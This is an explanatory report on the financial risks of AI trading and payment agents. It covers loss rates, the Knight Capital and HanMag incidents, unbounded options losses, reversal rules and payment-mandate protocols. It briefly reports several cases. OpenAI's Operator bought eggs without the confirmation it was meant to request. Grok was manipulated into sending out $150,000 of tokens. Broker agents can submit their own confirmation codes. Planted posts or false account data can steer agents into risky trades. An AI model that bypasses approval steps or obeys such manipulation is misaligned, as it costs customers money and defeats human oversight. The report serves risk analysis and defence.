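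LLMs have done better on narrower tasks than on running a portfolio. The trading firm Optiver gave several models the exam it sets its interns, and its *Where AI trading models work (and where they still fall short)* calls them surprisingly good at learning the basics, such as pricing simple scenarios and reasoning through rules. Intelligent Alpha, an investment firm, tests ten models on predicting the direction of companies' earnings estimates. ChatGPT was right 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, the best result so far, according to ThinkAdvisor. How impressive that is depends on how often estimates rise. If they rose in 65% of cases, always guessing "up" would do nearly as well. The firm's head says the models tend to improve with each release, though he runs a fund that relies on them.

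Human professionals often trail the market too. ThinkAdvisor notes that most actively managed funds do worse than the broad market. Agents in the contests are also at a disadvantage because they lack a large hedge fund's private research and fast execution. Even so, the blog Flat Circle tracked 11 such contests and found that the median model made money in only two.

*When AI Trading Works, You Won't Hear About It*, from the investment blog magis, describes the public results so far as indistinguishable from random. As the title suggests, a successful strategy would probably stay secret, since competitors who copied it would erode the profit. The public record may therefore miss the best agents, as well as some of the worst, because few firms would volunteer that an agent had lost their clients' money.

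## How fast and how large can losses grow before someone stops them?

Trading software can lose a great deal of money by repeating a small error thousands of times or by placing a single bad order. Switching the software off quickly limits the losses from repeated errors, but it does little about a bad order that has already gone through.

### The time it takes to stop

For a repeated error, the loss is roughly:

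loss = loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to halt)

The loss rate is the money lost per minute while an error continues. Suppose an agent loses £1,000 a minute. A supervisor notices after 10 minutes, spends 15 deciding what to do, and needs another 5 to find someone who can disconnect the agent. By then, the firm has lost £30,000.

Human sign-off mainly affects how long it takes to detect an error. An approver who spots the error in the first order rejects the order before the firm loses anything. If the approver misses it, deciding to stop the agent and halting it take as long as they would without sign-off. Approval also slows the losses, because a person who spends ten seconds on each order can approve only 270 in 45 minutes. If a firm replaces the approver with someone who watches the agent, that person can notice an error only after the agent has acted on it.

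### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012 its software bought and sold billions of dollars' worth of shares by mistake. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, described the incident in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

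Knight used a program called a router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. The router still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter was supposed to stop Power Peg once it had traded enough shares to fill the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't retest Power Peg. In July 2012 it began installing new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the router's eight servers. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

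From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server started running Power Peg without a working counter to stop it. The router turned 212 small customer orders into millions of orders to exchanges. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

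Senior staff noticed the unusual positions at the opening, so Knight spent most of the 45 minutes deciding what to do and halting the trading. The positions were building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to anything that could block orders. Knight's monitoring screen did not show the limits or raise alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which caused Power Peg to run on those as well.

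Knight first put its loss at about $440 million before tax, according to a company statement quoted in The Global Treasurer's *Knight Capital Suffers US$440m Trading Loss from Software Glitch* (2012). It later raised the figure to $461.1 million, as *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012) reports. Even the first figure exceeded Knight's revenue of $289 million in the previous quarter.

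A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes is about $10 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, stopping the router after five seconds would have limited the loss to about $850,000.

This is only a rough estimate, because the loss did not build up evenly. Knight took the loss when it closed the unwanted positions. Popper (2012), in *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million*, explains that Knight's own buying had pushed prices up, and that it then had to sell the shares back for less. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Five seconds of orders would have moved prices less, so Knight would probably have lost less on each share. But the router may have traded faster than average in those first seconds.

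Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, they would have passed the unused $2 million limit within the first second. Knight's final loss was about 7% of the positions. If an automatic block had enforced the limit, and orders already on their way had taken the positions to $10 million, a 7% loss would have been $700,000.

A human check could also have prevented the incident. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. This would have meant signing off on the software once, days in advance. Approving each trade would have been impractical because the router made about 1,500 a second.

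### When people are too slow, or make it worse

The South Korean broker HanMag Securities stopped its software much sooner than Knight did, and still collapsed. In December 2013 an employee made an error entering the variables for an automated options-trading program, according to Asia Business Daily's *'2013 Hanmaek Investment Securities Incident' Ends with Deposit Insurance Corporation Losing*. The Korean news site Bizhankook reports that the system was shut down 143 seconds after the first wrong order. In that time HanMag lost 46.2 billion won, more than twice its equity of 20 billion won (Song, 2014, *Korea reveals derivatives safety measures*). At the average rate of loss, its equity would have been gone after 62 seconds.

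Few supervisors could notice a fault, decide what to do and shut a system down in 62 seconds. South Korea's Financial Services Commission therefore planned to block bad orders before they could trade. Its *Plan to Improve Security of Derivatives Transactions* (2014) would let investors place futures and options orders only within a certain range of the latest price.

People can also delay a halt by overriding an automatic control. On 20 August 2013, a configuration error at Goldman Sachs turned tentative options orders into real ones, all priced at $1. The bank sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour, according to the SEC (2015). Goldman's automatic blocks cut off outgoing orders when too many went out at once, but staff repeatedly lifted the blocks before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards (SEC Actions, *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*).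 Employees responsible for the blocks did not fully understand the bank's policy on lifting them. Exchanges executed about 1.5 million contracts within minutes of the opening. Goldman faced a potential loss of $500 million, but lost about $38 million after the exchanges cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

### What carries over to AI agents

These firms used programs that followed fixed instructions, not AI agents, and the trouble began when someone installed or configured the programs wrongly. The safeguards the firms lacked would matter just as much with an agent. A firm needs a control between the software and the exchange that can block orders, and staff who know when to disconnect the software. It also needs a second person to review changes to the agent's prompt, tools or model, even if nobody approves individual trades.

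The speed of Knight's losses is a poorer guide to how fast an AI agent could lose money. The models in the first Alpha Arena contest made a decision every two or three minutes, or about 15 to 22 in the 45 minutes that Knight's faulty trading lasted. An agent this slow could lose money at Knight's rate only if its orders were enormous, if many copies of it ran at once, or if it passed its orders to a faster program.

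Detection, however, could take longer. Knight's router sent orders that no customer had asked for, and a program could have caught this by comparing incoming and outgoing orders. But an agent's bad trade may look like any other trade and come with a sensible explanation. If an agent loses £2,000 a day by accepting poor prices, and nobody notices until a quarterly review 63 trading days later, the firm will have lost £126,000 without an alarming loss on any single day. Lending errors can take even longer to appear, because a borrower may pay for months before defaulting, while the agent continues to approve similar applicants.

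### How much one order can lose

An investor who buys $1,000 of shares with her own money can lose at most $1,000. With options, the maximum loss isn't always so obvious. A put option gives its buyer the right to sell shares at a set price, called the strike, and a standard US contract covers 100 shares. The seller receives a payment, called the premium, but may have to buy the shares at the strike even if they have become worthless.

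Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs*, describe a trader who sells a put with a strike of $100 and buys another with a strike of $95. After paying for the second put, the trader keeps $1 per share, or $100 per contract. If the share price falls below $95, the put the trader bought gains as much from any further fall as the other one loses. The trader can therefore lose at most the $5 difference between the strikes minus the $1 received, which is $4 per share, or $400 per contract. Without the second put, the maximum loss is (100 − 1) × 100 = $9,900, about 25 times as much.

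The table works out the result per contract at different share prices when the options expire.

| Share price at expiry | With the $95 put | Without the $95 put |
|---|---|---|
| $100 or more | $100 gain | $100 gain |
| $97 | $200 loss | $200 loss |
| $95 | $400 loss | $400 loss |
| $90 | $400 loss | $900 loss |
| $50 | $400 loss | $4,900 loss |
| $0 | $400 loss | $9,900 loss |

The example keeps the premium at $1 in both cases. In practice, a trader who didn't buy the second put would save its cost, so the unprotected position would do slightly better in every row. This makes the danger hard to detect from results, because as long as the share stays above $95, an agent that leaves out the protection will seem slightly more profitable than one that pays for it.

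The loss on an unprotected put can be large, but it is limited because a share price can't fall below zero. A call option gives its buyer the right to buy shares at a set price, and a seller who doesn't own those shares faces unlimited losses. Someone who sells a $100 call for $1 per share without owning the shares loses $4,900 per contract if the price rises to $150 and $19,900 if it rises to $300. In 2018, a fund run by human managers had sold natural-gas options with no offsetting position. After gas prices jumped by 18%, it told about 290 clients that their money was gone and that they might owe more.

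A kill switch would stop an agent from selling more of these options, but the firm would still have to buy back the ones already sold at the current price. If bad news arrives overnight, the price may have moved too far before anyone can trade, so the firm has to block the sell order before it reaches the market.

An agent might drop the protective put because it misread its instructions, or because of something it read. Wang and Saxena point out that an attacker would not have to lie to cause this. A post describing protective puts as a cost that rarely pays off would be true in most months, so it would pass a fact-check.

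The agent's own risk figures may not help either. In an experiment the two researchers cite, a share-trading agent lost 61%, instead of gaining 0.9%, when it was given false information about the state of its account. Its position utilisation, a measure of how much of its capital it had committed, rose from 21% to 647%.

Human sign-off helps here only if the approver understands the order. A customer asked to approve selling a put for a premium may well think it routine, especially if the screen doesn't show the maximum loss. Requiring approval for each order limits how often an agent can trade, but it doesn't cap the loss on an approved order.

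### What options agents can already do

Robinhood at first let agents trade only shares, but has since announced options trading by agents for all its US customers. The US chief executive of the trading platform Moomoo estimates that agents could account for about 20% of the platform's trading volume by the end of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds*. The article also describes a 19-year-old whose agent picks and places options trades at the broker Public, and whose account has grown from $3,000 to $8,000 within a few months. Selling one unprotected put like the one in the example could lose him more than $8,000, although the article doesn't say whether his account allows such trades.

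To find out what such agents can do, Wang and Saxena searched GitHub, brokers' documentation and academic research. They scored 26 systems, including all eight agent interfaces they found at brokers. "Can trade without approval" in the table means that a customer can use the system without approving each order.

| Type of system | Scored | Can place orders | Can trade without approval | Can reach unbounded loss | Pre-trade limit outside the model |
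|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brokers' own interfaces | 8 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Open-source projects with at least 20 stars | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Less popular open-source projects | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Academic systems | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 22 | 17 | 13 | 10 |

Ten of the 17 systems that can trade without approval have no approval step. The other seven have one that is off by default, that can be turned off, or that the agent can complete itself. The broker tastytrade, for example, requires a confirmation code for each order, but the agent that requests the code can also submit it. An open-source tool for Charles Schwab accounts asks for human approval unless the user starts it with an option called "jesus-take-the-wheel".

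The interfaces of three brokers, OKX, Public and Webull, have no approval step, allow uncovered options and lack a pre-trade limit outside the model. Webull's code contains limits on order size, but its check on options orders doesn't use them. The tools from Interactive Brokers and TradeStation require the customer to approve every order, but losses can still be unbounded because the customer may approve an uncovered call.

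Wang and Saxena counted mandatory human approval as a pre-trade limit, so not all of the ten systems with a limit have an automatic one. Three of the ten require a person to approve every order. A cap on order size doesn't prevent unbounded loss either, because selling even one uncovered call has no maximum loss. Four of the 13 systems that can reach unbounded loss have a pre-trade limit. A more useful check calculates the most an order could lose and rejects the order if that amount is too high. Only four of the 22 systems that can place orders do this, and none of those four can reach unbounded loss.

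Robinhood and the broker Alpaca prevent unbounded losses by refusing uncovered options. Their customers' agents can still sell a put if the account holds enough cash to buy the shares. With a strike of $100 and a premium of $1, this position can lose at most $9,900 per contract. The cash requirement ensures that the customer can cover the loss, but the agent could still lose nearly all of that cash.

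The findings on the 13 systems describe what an agent could do under the most permissive settings, in an account with the broker's highest level of options approval. Many customers don't have that approval, so their agents could not sell an uncovered call. Wang and Saxena also scored the documentation and code at a single point in time, without running the agents. They would therefore count a safeguard as missing if the broker uses it but doesn't document it, and as present even if a customer has switched it off. One person did the scoring with help from an LLM, and no second person checked it by scoring independently.

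The totals also depend on which systems the study included. The researchers picked the nine less popular projects to cover a range of designs, so they can't be used to estimate how common a safeguard is. Among the other 17 systems, 11 could reach unbounded loss and only four had a pre-trade limit. The study also leaves out trading firms' private systems, which may have much better controls.

Wang and Saxena found no public report of an actual loss caused by an autonomous options agent. This is only mildly reassuring because most of these agents are very new. Of the 215 relevant projects on GitHub, 198 dated from 2026, and 129 appeared in the two weeks around one programming contest. Selling unprotected options also tends to bring small, regular gains until prices move sharply, so an agent could do it for months before anyone learned how much it could lose.

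## Which trades, payments and loans can be undone?

Whether a firm can undo an AI agent's trade, payment or loan depends on the type of transaction. People call a transaction "irreversible" for three different reasons.

A completed transfer of money or securities may be legally final. Settlement finality is the point after which nobody can revoke the transfer, even if the sender goes bankrupt. Payment systems and the law set this point so that recipients can safely spend the money or pass on the securities. The sender may still have a separate claim against the recipient for the same amount.

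A payment may be recoverable only if the recipient agrees to return it. A company that pays the wrong supplier can ask for the money back, and an honest supplier will return it. If the supplier refuses, the company has to sue. Citibank spent two years in litigation to recover about $500 million it had mistakenly sent to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon.

Undoing a transaction may cost money. An investor who bought the wrong shares can sell them a minute later, but perhaps for less than she paid.

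The table compares six transactions. Rules for cards, transfers and loans vary by country and provider, so those entries describe typical arrangements.

| Transaction | Who can reverse it | Time limit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade on a US stock exchange | The exchange, if the price was far enough off; otherwise the trader can only make an opposite trade | Usually 30 minutes to ask the exchange | Little if the exchange cancels; otherwise fees and any difference in price |
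| Card payment | The retailer, through a refund, or the card issuer, through a chargeback | Often about 120 days for a chargeback | Usually little for the cardholder |
| Instant bank transfer | The recipient, by sending the money back | Years to sue, but the recipient can spend the money within minutes | Legal fees if the recipient refuses |
| Blockchain transfer | The recipient, by sending the money back | The same, if the sender can find out who the recipient is | Often the whole amount |
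| Loan paid out | The borrower, by repaying early; the lender, if the borrower lied or broke the terms | Depends on the contract | Interest for the borrower; a discount if the lender sells the loan |
| Loan refused | The lender, by reconsidering | Any time | Little for the lender, but the applicant may have lost the purchase |

### When an exchange cancels a trade

A trader can cancel an order until the exchange matches it with another, because the match creates a contract with the other party. Suppose an agent orders 50,000 shares instead of 5,000, and a supervisor cancels the order after the exchange has filled 30,000. The cancellation stops the other 20,000, but the firm still owns 25,000 more shares than it wanted. If the agent records the whole order as cancelled, it may plan its next trades as if it had bought nothing.

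US exchanges can void a trade that was "clearly erroneous", but they judge this mainly by price. Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* normally gives a firm 30 minutes after the trade to file a complaint, and the exchange generally rules within another 30. A broker's customers may need to act sooner. Instinet's *Clearly Erroneous Transaction Policy* gives its clients 20 minutes to submit a request. If Instinet sent the order on to an exchange, it can only ask that exchange for a ruling.

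Nasdaq compares the price of the trade with a reference price, usually that of the last sale before it. The trade has to be worse by at least the following percentage:

| Reference price or event | Regular hours, for shares without price bands | Before or after regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
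| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

Suppose a stock last traded at $40, and an agent buys 10,000 shares after the market closes. Nasdaq can void the trade if the agent pays $44 a share, but at $43.90 the trade will normally stand, and the firm will have paid $39,000 more than it would have at the last price.

During regular hours, the Limit Up-Limit Down system blocks trades in most US-listed shares if the price is outside a band around the share's recent price. Nasdaq therefore generally won't review a regular-hours trade in these shares unless something unusual happened, such as the bands being unavailable or the trade going through during a halt. *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from FINRA, which oversees US brokers, applies the same percentages to off-exchange trades. So an agent that buys ten times too many shares at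 the market price at 11 a.m. has no grounds for a complaint, however obvious the mistake.

Many traders wanted the rules to be this strict. In a 2022 rule filing, the exchange operator MIAX cited years of feedback from firms that wanted more certainty that trades inside the bands would stand. A firm that sold shares to a faulty agent may already have bought others to replace them, so cancelling the sale would leave it with shares it doesn't want. In September 2022 the SEC approved a proposal by another exchange, Cboe BZX, to limit reviews during regular hours where the bands already give similar protection.

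The threshold for cancelling trades is strictest when an error affects many securities because, FINRA says, "immediate finality" may be necessary to keep the market orderly. An agent that overpays for a single $60 stock after hours can have the trade cancelled if the price is off by at least 6%, but if its errors affect 20 stocks, the prices must be off by at least 30%. When prices are that far off, cancellation can save a firm a lot of money, as it did for Goldman Sachs after its options error in 2013.

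If the exchange won't cancel the trade, the firm can sell the shares it didn't want. Suppose it bought the extra 25,000 at $20 and sells them at an average of $19.70, partly because its own selling pushes the price down. It loses $7,500 plus fees. Later price moves no longer affect the firm, but it still bears that loss, and both trades still have to settle. The firm could instead wait for the price to recover, but it would be betting on shares it never meant to hold.

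### Getting a payment back

Card payments offer the best chance of recovery. In a chargeback, the card issuer takes a disputed payment back from the retailer's bank. The cardholder must give a reason that the card network accepts, such as fraud or goods that never arrived, and the retailer can contest the chargeback.

An AI agent's mistakes don't fit these reasons well. If an agent orders the wrong printer and the shop delivers it, the shop has done nothing wrong, and the customer gave the agent the card. Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that the retailer Target now classifies purchases through agents as authorised by the customer, and that Chase has warned customers that authorised transactions might not be reversible. Wells Fargo's new terms treat every transaction an agent initiates as authorised, according to National Law Review's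 *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents*. Such terms don't automatically override federal consumer law, which may still protect customers against some unauthorised electronic payments.

British credit card users have a further protection, Section 75, which lets them claim against the card company if a retailer breaks the contract on a purchase costing between £100 and £30,000. The consumer group Which? says it is not yet known whether Section 75 or chargeback covers purchases made through an AI platform, according to Media Drum World's *Meta's Muse AI shopper* (2026). The article adds that human sign-off can weaken a customer's case, because a shopper who taps "yes" on a wrong order may find it harder to argue that the mistake wasn't hers.

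A consumer may still be able to return goods that an AI agent bought. UK law lets consumers cancel most online orders within 14 days of delivery, however they paid. In November 2026 an AI agent bought nine pizzas from Papa John's in an FCA test, paying from a Lloyds account without a card. TrueLayer, the payment firm involved, said existing buyer protection rules would apply if an agent ordered the wrong product. However, the right to cancel generally excludes perishable food such as pizza.

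An instant bank transfer reaches the recipient within seconds. The sender's bank can ask for the money back, but the recipient's bank will normally return it only if the recipient agrees. A payment on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers keep without a central operator, involves no bank that could return the money. Some companies that issue digital dollars can freeze them, usually at the request of the police or a court, but many other tokens have no issuer with that power.

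Financial transactions are hard to reverse, and *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for AI agents that trade and pay, criticises research on LLM security for often ignoring this. One remedy is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer receives what it ordered. The survey describes a payment protocol from the crypto exchange OKX whose escrow and dispute features were still "forthcoming". It also cites an unaudited figure of over $3 million in transactions made without escrow or verification between agents on another platform. In April 2026, researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and elsewhere proposed a standard that would give agents' transactions protections similar to escrow and insurance (Fortune, 2026).

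### Loans and refusals

If a bank's AI agent lends £10,000 to an unsuitable borrower, the bank usually can't demand the money back the next day. Unless the borrower lied or breaks the terms, the bank has to wait for the repayments or sell the loan for less than the borrower owes. The borrower can back out more easily, since a British consumer can usually withdraw from a credit agreement within 14 days by repaying the loan with interest.

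A bank can reverse a refusal at any time, but the applicant may not be able to wait. By the time a bank reconsiders the bakery's application, the bakery may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, or someone else may have bought the oven. A wrongful refusal also doesn't appear as a loss in the bank's accounts, so the bank may never have a reason to review it.

### The same $50,000 mistake, paid three ways

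Suppose that at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a company's agent sends $50,000 meant for a machinery supplier to an unrelated business with a similar name. The treasurer notices at 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later.

If the agent paid by card, the treasurer asks the business for a refund and, if it refuses, disputes the payment. The business can't show that it delivered anything, so the company has a good chance of getting the full $50,000 back, though it may take weeks.

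If the agent used an instant transfer, the business has had the money since Friday evening. It might return the $50,000 when the bank asks. If the business refuses, the company can sue, but legal fees could take a large share of whatever the company recovers. If the business has spent the money and gone bankrupt, the company may get back very little.

If the agent sent digital dollars over a blockchain, the treasurer can see which address received them but may not know who controls it. The recipient has had a weekend to send them elsewhere. The company loses all $50,000 unless the recipient returns the money or someone freezes it in time.

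These differences affect how much a check beforehand is worth. Suppose a person's review costs $10 per payment. If an error costs the full $50,000, the reviews pay for themselves by preventing one error in every 5,000 payments. If the firm recovers 90% of a mistaken card payment on average, the error costs only $5,000, and the reviews would need to prevent one in every 500. A firm could therefore reasonably drop human sign-off for card payments and keep it for blockchain transfers, even if its agent were equally reliable with both.

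### Less time to notice an error

The United States cut the settlement time for most share trades from two business days to one in May 2024, and the UK and the EU plan to follow in October 2027. The change gives staff one less day to find a wrong account number or a missing delivery before the shares and money change hands. It hardly affects a firm's right to have an ordinary trade cancelled, because that right usually expires after 30 minutes.

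One-day settlement limits how far back FINRA can go when an error lasts several days. FINRA can void a series of trades that all relied on the same badly wrong information about a share issue, but not trades that have reached their settlement date. Suppose traders rely on such information on Monday and Tuesday, and FINRA discovers the problem on Tuesday afternoon. It could void both days' trades under two-day settlement, but only Tuesday's under one-day settlement, because Monday's have already reached their settlement date.

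The change is greater for payments. Older systems process many payments in batches on working days, so a payment entered on Friday evening may still be waiting on Monday morning, when the treasurer could withdraw it. Instant systems also run at night and at weekends. In the $50,000 example, a batch payment would have protected the company over the weekend, but its agent used an instant transfer, so the recipient had 63 hours to spend the money.

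Trading hours are growing longer. Nasdaq has proposed a night session, which its rules on clearly erroneous trades would cover, according to an SEC notice. If the 30-minute deadline stayed the same, a firm whose agent made a mistake at 3 a.m. would have to complain by 3:30. Monitoring software can raise an alarm, but the firm would still need someone awake to decide whether to file. Nasdaq's online complaint form includes a simple arithmetic problem, apparently to keep out automated submissions.

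### Money that agents have sent by mistake

In February 2026 an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde gave a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency named after it. Its creator, Nik Pash, an OpenAI employee, had given it $50,000 and told it to make $1 million. SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* reports that the stranger had asked for money to treat his uncle's tetanus, and that the agent meant to send about $300 in tokens. Pash later explained that a crash had wiped the agent's recent memory, including that it already owned about 52 million tokens. After buying a few more, it checked its balance, mistook the whole amount for the new purchase and sent it all.

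The size of the loss depends on how one values the tokens. SolanaFloor put them at about $441,000 and ForkLog at about $250,000, but the stranger sold them within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. Neither outlet reports that he returned anything. The agent's wallet later rose above $300,000, but the increase came from trading fees and renewed interest in the token, not from recovering the lost tokens.

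An attacker manipulated Grok, xAI's chatbot, into sending about $150,000 of tokens from a wallet provided by the crypto service Bankr. Bankr says 80% of the money has come back and the rest is in dispute, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

The third case was much smaller. A Washington Post columnist, whose article the NZ Herald republished, asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, including fees and a tip, using a card he had saved on a grocery site. It was supposed to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and OpenAI admitted the mistake. The columnist found out from a phone alert after the payment had gone through, and he doesn't mention a refund.

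None of these agents belonged to a bank or broker. Two of the three cases involved blockchains, where anyone can see a mistaken transfer, but a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier from a bank account can keep the mistake private. The cases therefore can't show how often agents send money by mistake, or how much of that money their owners usually recover.

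## How can a bank or broker tell who stands behind an agent's instruction?

A bank or broker can usually tell that an instruction came with a valid login, but not whether the customer or an AI agent used that login. Even if it knows that an agent sent the instruction, it may not know what the customer allowed the agent to do. It also has only seconds to find out before an instant transfer or a blockchain payment goes through.

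### What the usual checks prove

A bank identifies its customers when they open an account. It checks a person's passport and address or, for a company, who owns it and who may sign for it. These checks link the account to a real person or business, but they don't show who sends later instructions.

A login gives the bank some evidence of who sent an instruction, because the sender must know the password. For many online payments, EU and UK rules also require strong customer authentication. The customer must provide at least two of three things: something she knows (such as a password), something she has (such as her phone) and something she is (such as a fingerprint). The bank must also tie this approval to the amount and the payee, so a code for paying £50 to a shoe shop can't release £5,000 to someone else. Before a company makes a large transfer, a bank employee may call it on a number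 already on file to confirm the payment.

All these checks assume that a person is present when the account opens and when the money moves. The bank concludes that whoever passed the check saw the payment and wanted it. That conclusion can be wrong even without agents. PYMNTS's *Agentic AI and Banks* reports that fraud by unauthorised parties makes up 71% of fraud incidents and losses at US financial institutions, driven largely by stolen credentials and account takeovers. Banks could treat that problem as telling customers from thieves, but an agent may have the customer's permission to log in and still make a payment she doesn't want.

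### What fails when an agent holds the credentials

Suppose the treasurer who pays for the manufacturer's steel gives an agent her bank login so that it can check balances. A valid login no longer shows that she wants a payment. If the agent can also read the one-time codes on her phone, it can pass strong customer authentication, although a fingerprint request would still stop it. Kumari notes in *As AI agents enter festive shopping, banks warn of fraud* that banks have long told customers never to share PINs, passwords or one-time codes. A customer who sets up an agent this way has to ignore that advice.

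Agents also make the bank's fraud detection less reliable. Banks look at how fast a customer types, which device she uses, where she is and when she normally logs in. An agent on a rented server may fill in a payment form instantly at 3 a.m., much as a criminal's program would. Suppose a bank has a million logins a day, of which 200 come from criminals' programs, and no customers use agents. An alarm for automated behaviour then flags only criminals. If customers' agents later account for 1% of logins, the alarm also flags about 10,000 harmless logins, and fewer than 2% of those it flags are criminal. The bank could make the alarm less sensitive, but it would then miss more criminals. An agent that works through the treasurer's own browser may not trigger the alarm.

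Maker-checker can fail without anyone deciding to drop it. The clerk might use the agent to prepare payments, while the treasurer lets the same agent sort her mailbox, where the bank sends her release codes. The bank sees two approvals, but both come from the agent, much as an agent at tastytrade can confirm its own orders. A call-back is harder to defeat, but if a voice agent answers the treasury's phone, the bank may still get its confirmation from software instead of a person.

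### Four questions about every instruction

Suppose an agent tells the manufacturer's bank to pay £240,000 for steel. The bank has to answer four separate questions:

- **Which agent is this?** The message may come from the software the company uses or from an impostor.
- **Whom does it act for?** It may act for the company, or only for a clerk who set it up without telling anyone.
- **What may it do?** The treasurer may have authorised it to pay approved suppliers up to £50,000.
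- **Does this payment fall within that authority?** A payment of £240,000 does not, even if the agent is genuine and the treasurer appointed it.

Mao and colleagues point out that rules on identifying customers are based on the assumption that the account holder is human. When an agent controls its own digital wallet, the customer could be the person who deployed it, the company that made the model or the developer of the software around it. They suggest that whoever deploys an agent should prove their identity when they deploy it, and that the platform running it should watch for money laundering.

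A company also has to show who inside it may delegate, because a clerk can't pass on authority she doesn't have. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of identity codes for companies, argues that existing law can already allocate responsibility for agents, but that a practical way to demonstrate delegated authority is missing. GLEIF has an interest in this conclusion, but a bank that sees only a user name and password does lack evidence of who delegated authority to the agent.

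### One purchase with a signed mandate

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is one attempt to supply evidence of who stands behind an agent's instruction. In April 2026 Google gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for secure logins, and released a version that supports payments with no human present. PPC Land's *FIDO Alliance forms working groups to lock down AI agent payments* (2026) explains that existing login and authorisation systems were designed for people to use directly, not for agents with delegated authority.

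AP2 turns the customer's mandate into a digitally signed document. A digital signature is a code that software computes from a message using a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and the check fails if even one digit of the message has changed.

AP2's *Life of a Transaction* gives the example of a customer who wants a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100. Suppose she will accept them from either of two shops, and only until Sunday. Under the current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase would go as follows:

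1. Her shopping agent drafts two "open" mandates. One says what it may buy and from which shops, and the other says how it may pay and how much. Both name the agent's public key and expire on Sunday.
2. A secure screen, for example in her phone's wallet, shows her these limits, and she signs them. The specification bars LLMs from running this screen, so the agent can't change what she sees there.
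3. On Friday one of the shops cuts the price to $94 and sends the agent a signed offer for the shoes.
4. The agent creates two "closed" mandates for this purchase and signs them with its own key. They contain a digital fingerprint of the shop's offer, so nobody can use them to pay for a different basket.
5. The company that holds her card details checks the signatures and confirms that $94 is within her limit. It then releases a payment credential for this purchase.
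6. The shop checks that the agent may buy these shoes from it. The shop's payment processor confirms that the credential belongs to this purchase and takes the payment.
7. The agent receives signed receipts. In a dispute, these and the mandates show what the customer authorised and what the agent bought.

Ordinary code makes all these checks, so the shop and the card company don't have to rely on the LLM's output to know whether it stayed within the limits. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a related standard for online checkouts, requires a shop to refuse an order without a mandate if the shop and the shopping platform have both agreed to use AP2's mandates (UCP, 2026).

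The evidence is weaker in some setups. AP2 can rely on a list of trusted agent providers instead of the customer's own key, so the shop has to take the provider's word that she agreed. AP2 also allows one company to run the agent, the secure screen and the card storage, which brings back much of the problem with a clerk who holds both logins. It forbids an agent to reuse an open mandate unless the previous attempt was rejected, but a hijacked agent could ignore that rule. The company holding the card details would therefore also need to track which mandates the agent has already used.

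### How Visa, Mastercard and x402 compare

Visa and Mastercard have built their designs around existing card payments. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets an agent sign its requests to a shop's website, so the shop can tell it from an unknown program. For the payment itself, Visa uses tokens, substitute card numbers that work only under set conditions. Mastercard's Agent Pay also identifies the agent in the payment. Its Verifiable Intent format, developed with Google, records what the customer allowed. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes Verifiable Intent as a complement to AP2, which sets out how the parties define and communicate the customer's permission. Verifiable Intent covers how they prove that permission to one another.

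The x402 protocol, started by the crypto exchange Coinbase, lets software buy data or computing power as needed. An agent requests a file, and the server replies with a price and payment instructions. The agent pays from a digital wallet and repeats the request. Nobody has to open an account with the seller or approve the payment, which suits purchases of a fraction of a cent.

| Question | AP2 | Visa | Mastercard | x402 |
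|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is this? | The key named in the mandate | A signature on its web requests | Agent Pay identifies it in the payment | Shows only which wallet paid |
| Whom does it act for? | The customer who signed, or whose provider vouches for her | The holder of the card behind the token | The customer whose key signed | No answer unless someone knows who owns the wallet |
| What may it do? | Signed limits on shops, items and payment | Controls attached to the payment credential | Signed limits in Verifiable Intent | Whatever the wallet's owner allows |
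| Is this payment within its authority? | The shop and the holder of the card details check | Visa and the card issuer can check | The shop, Mastercard and the card issuer can check | The seller checks only that it received the right payment |

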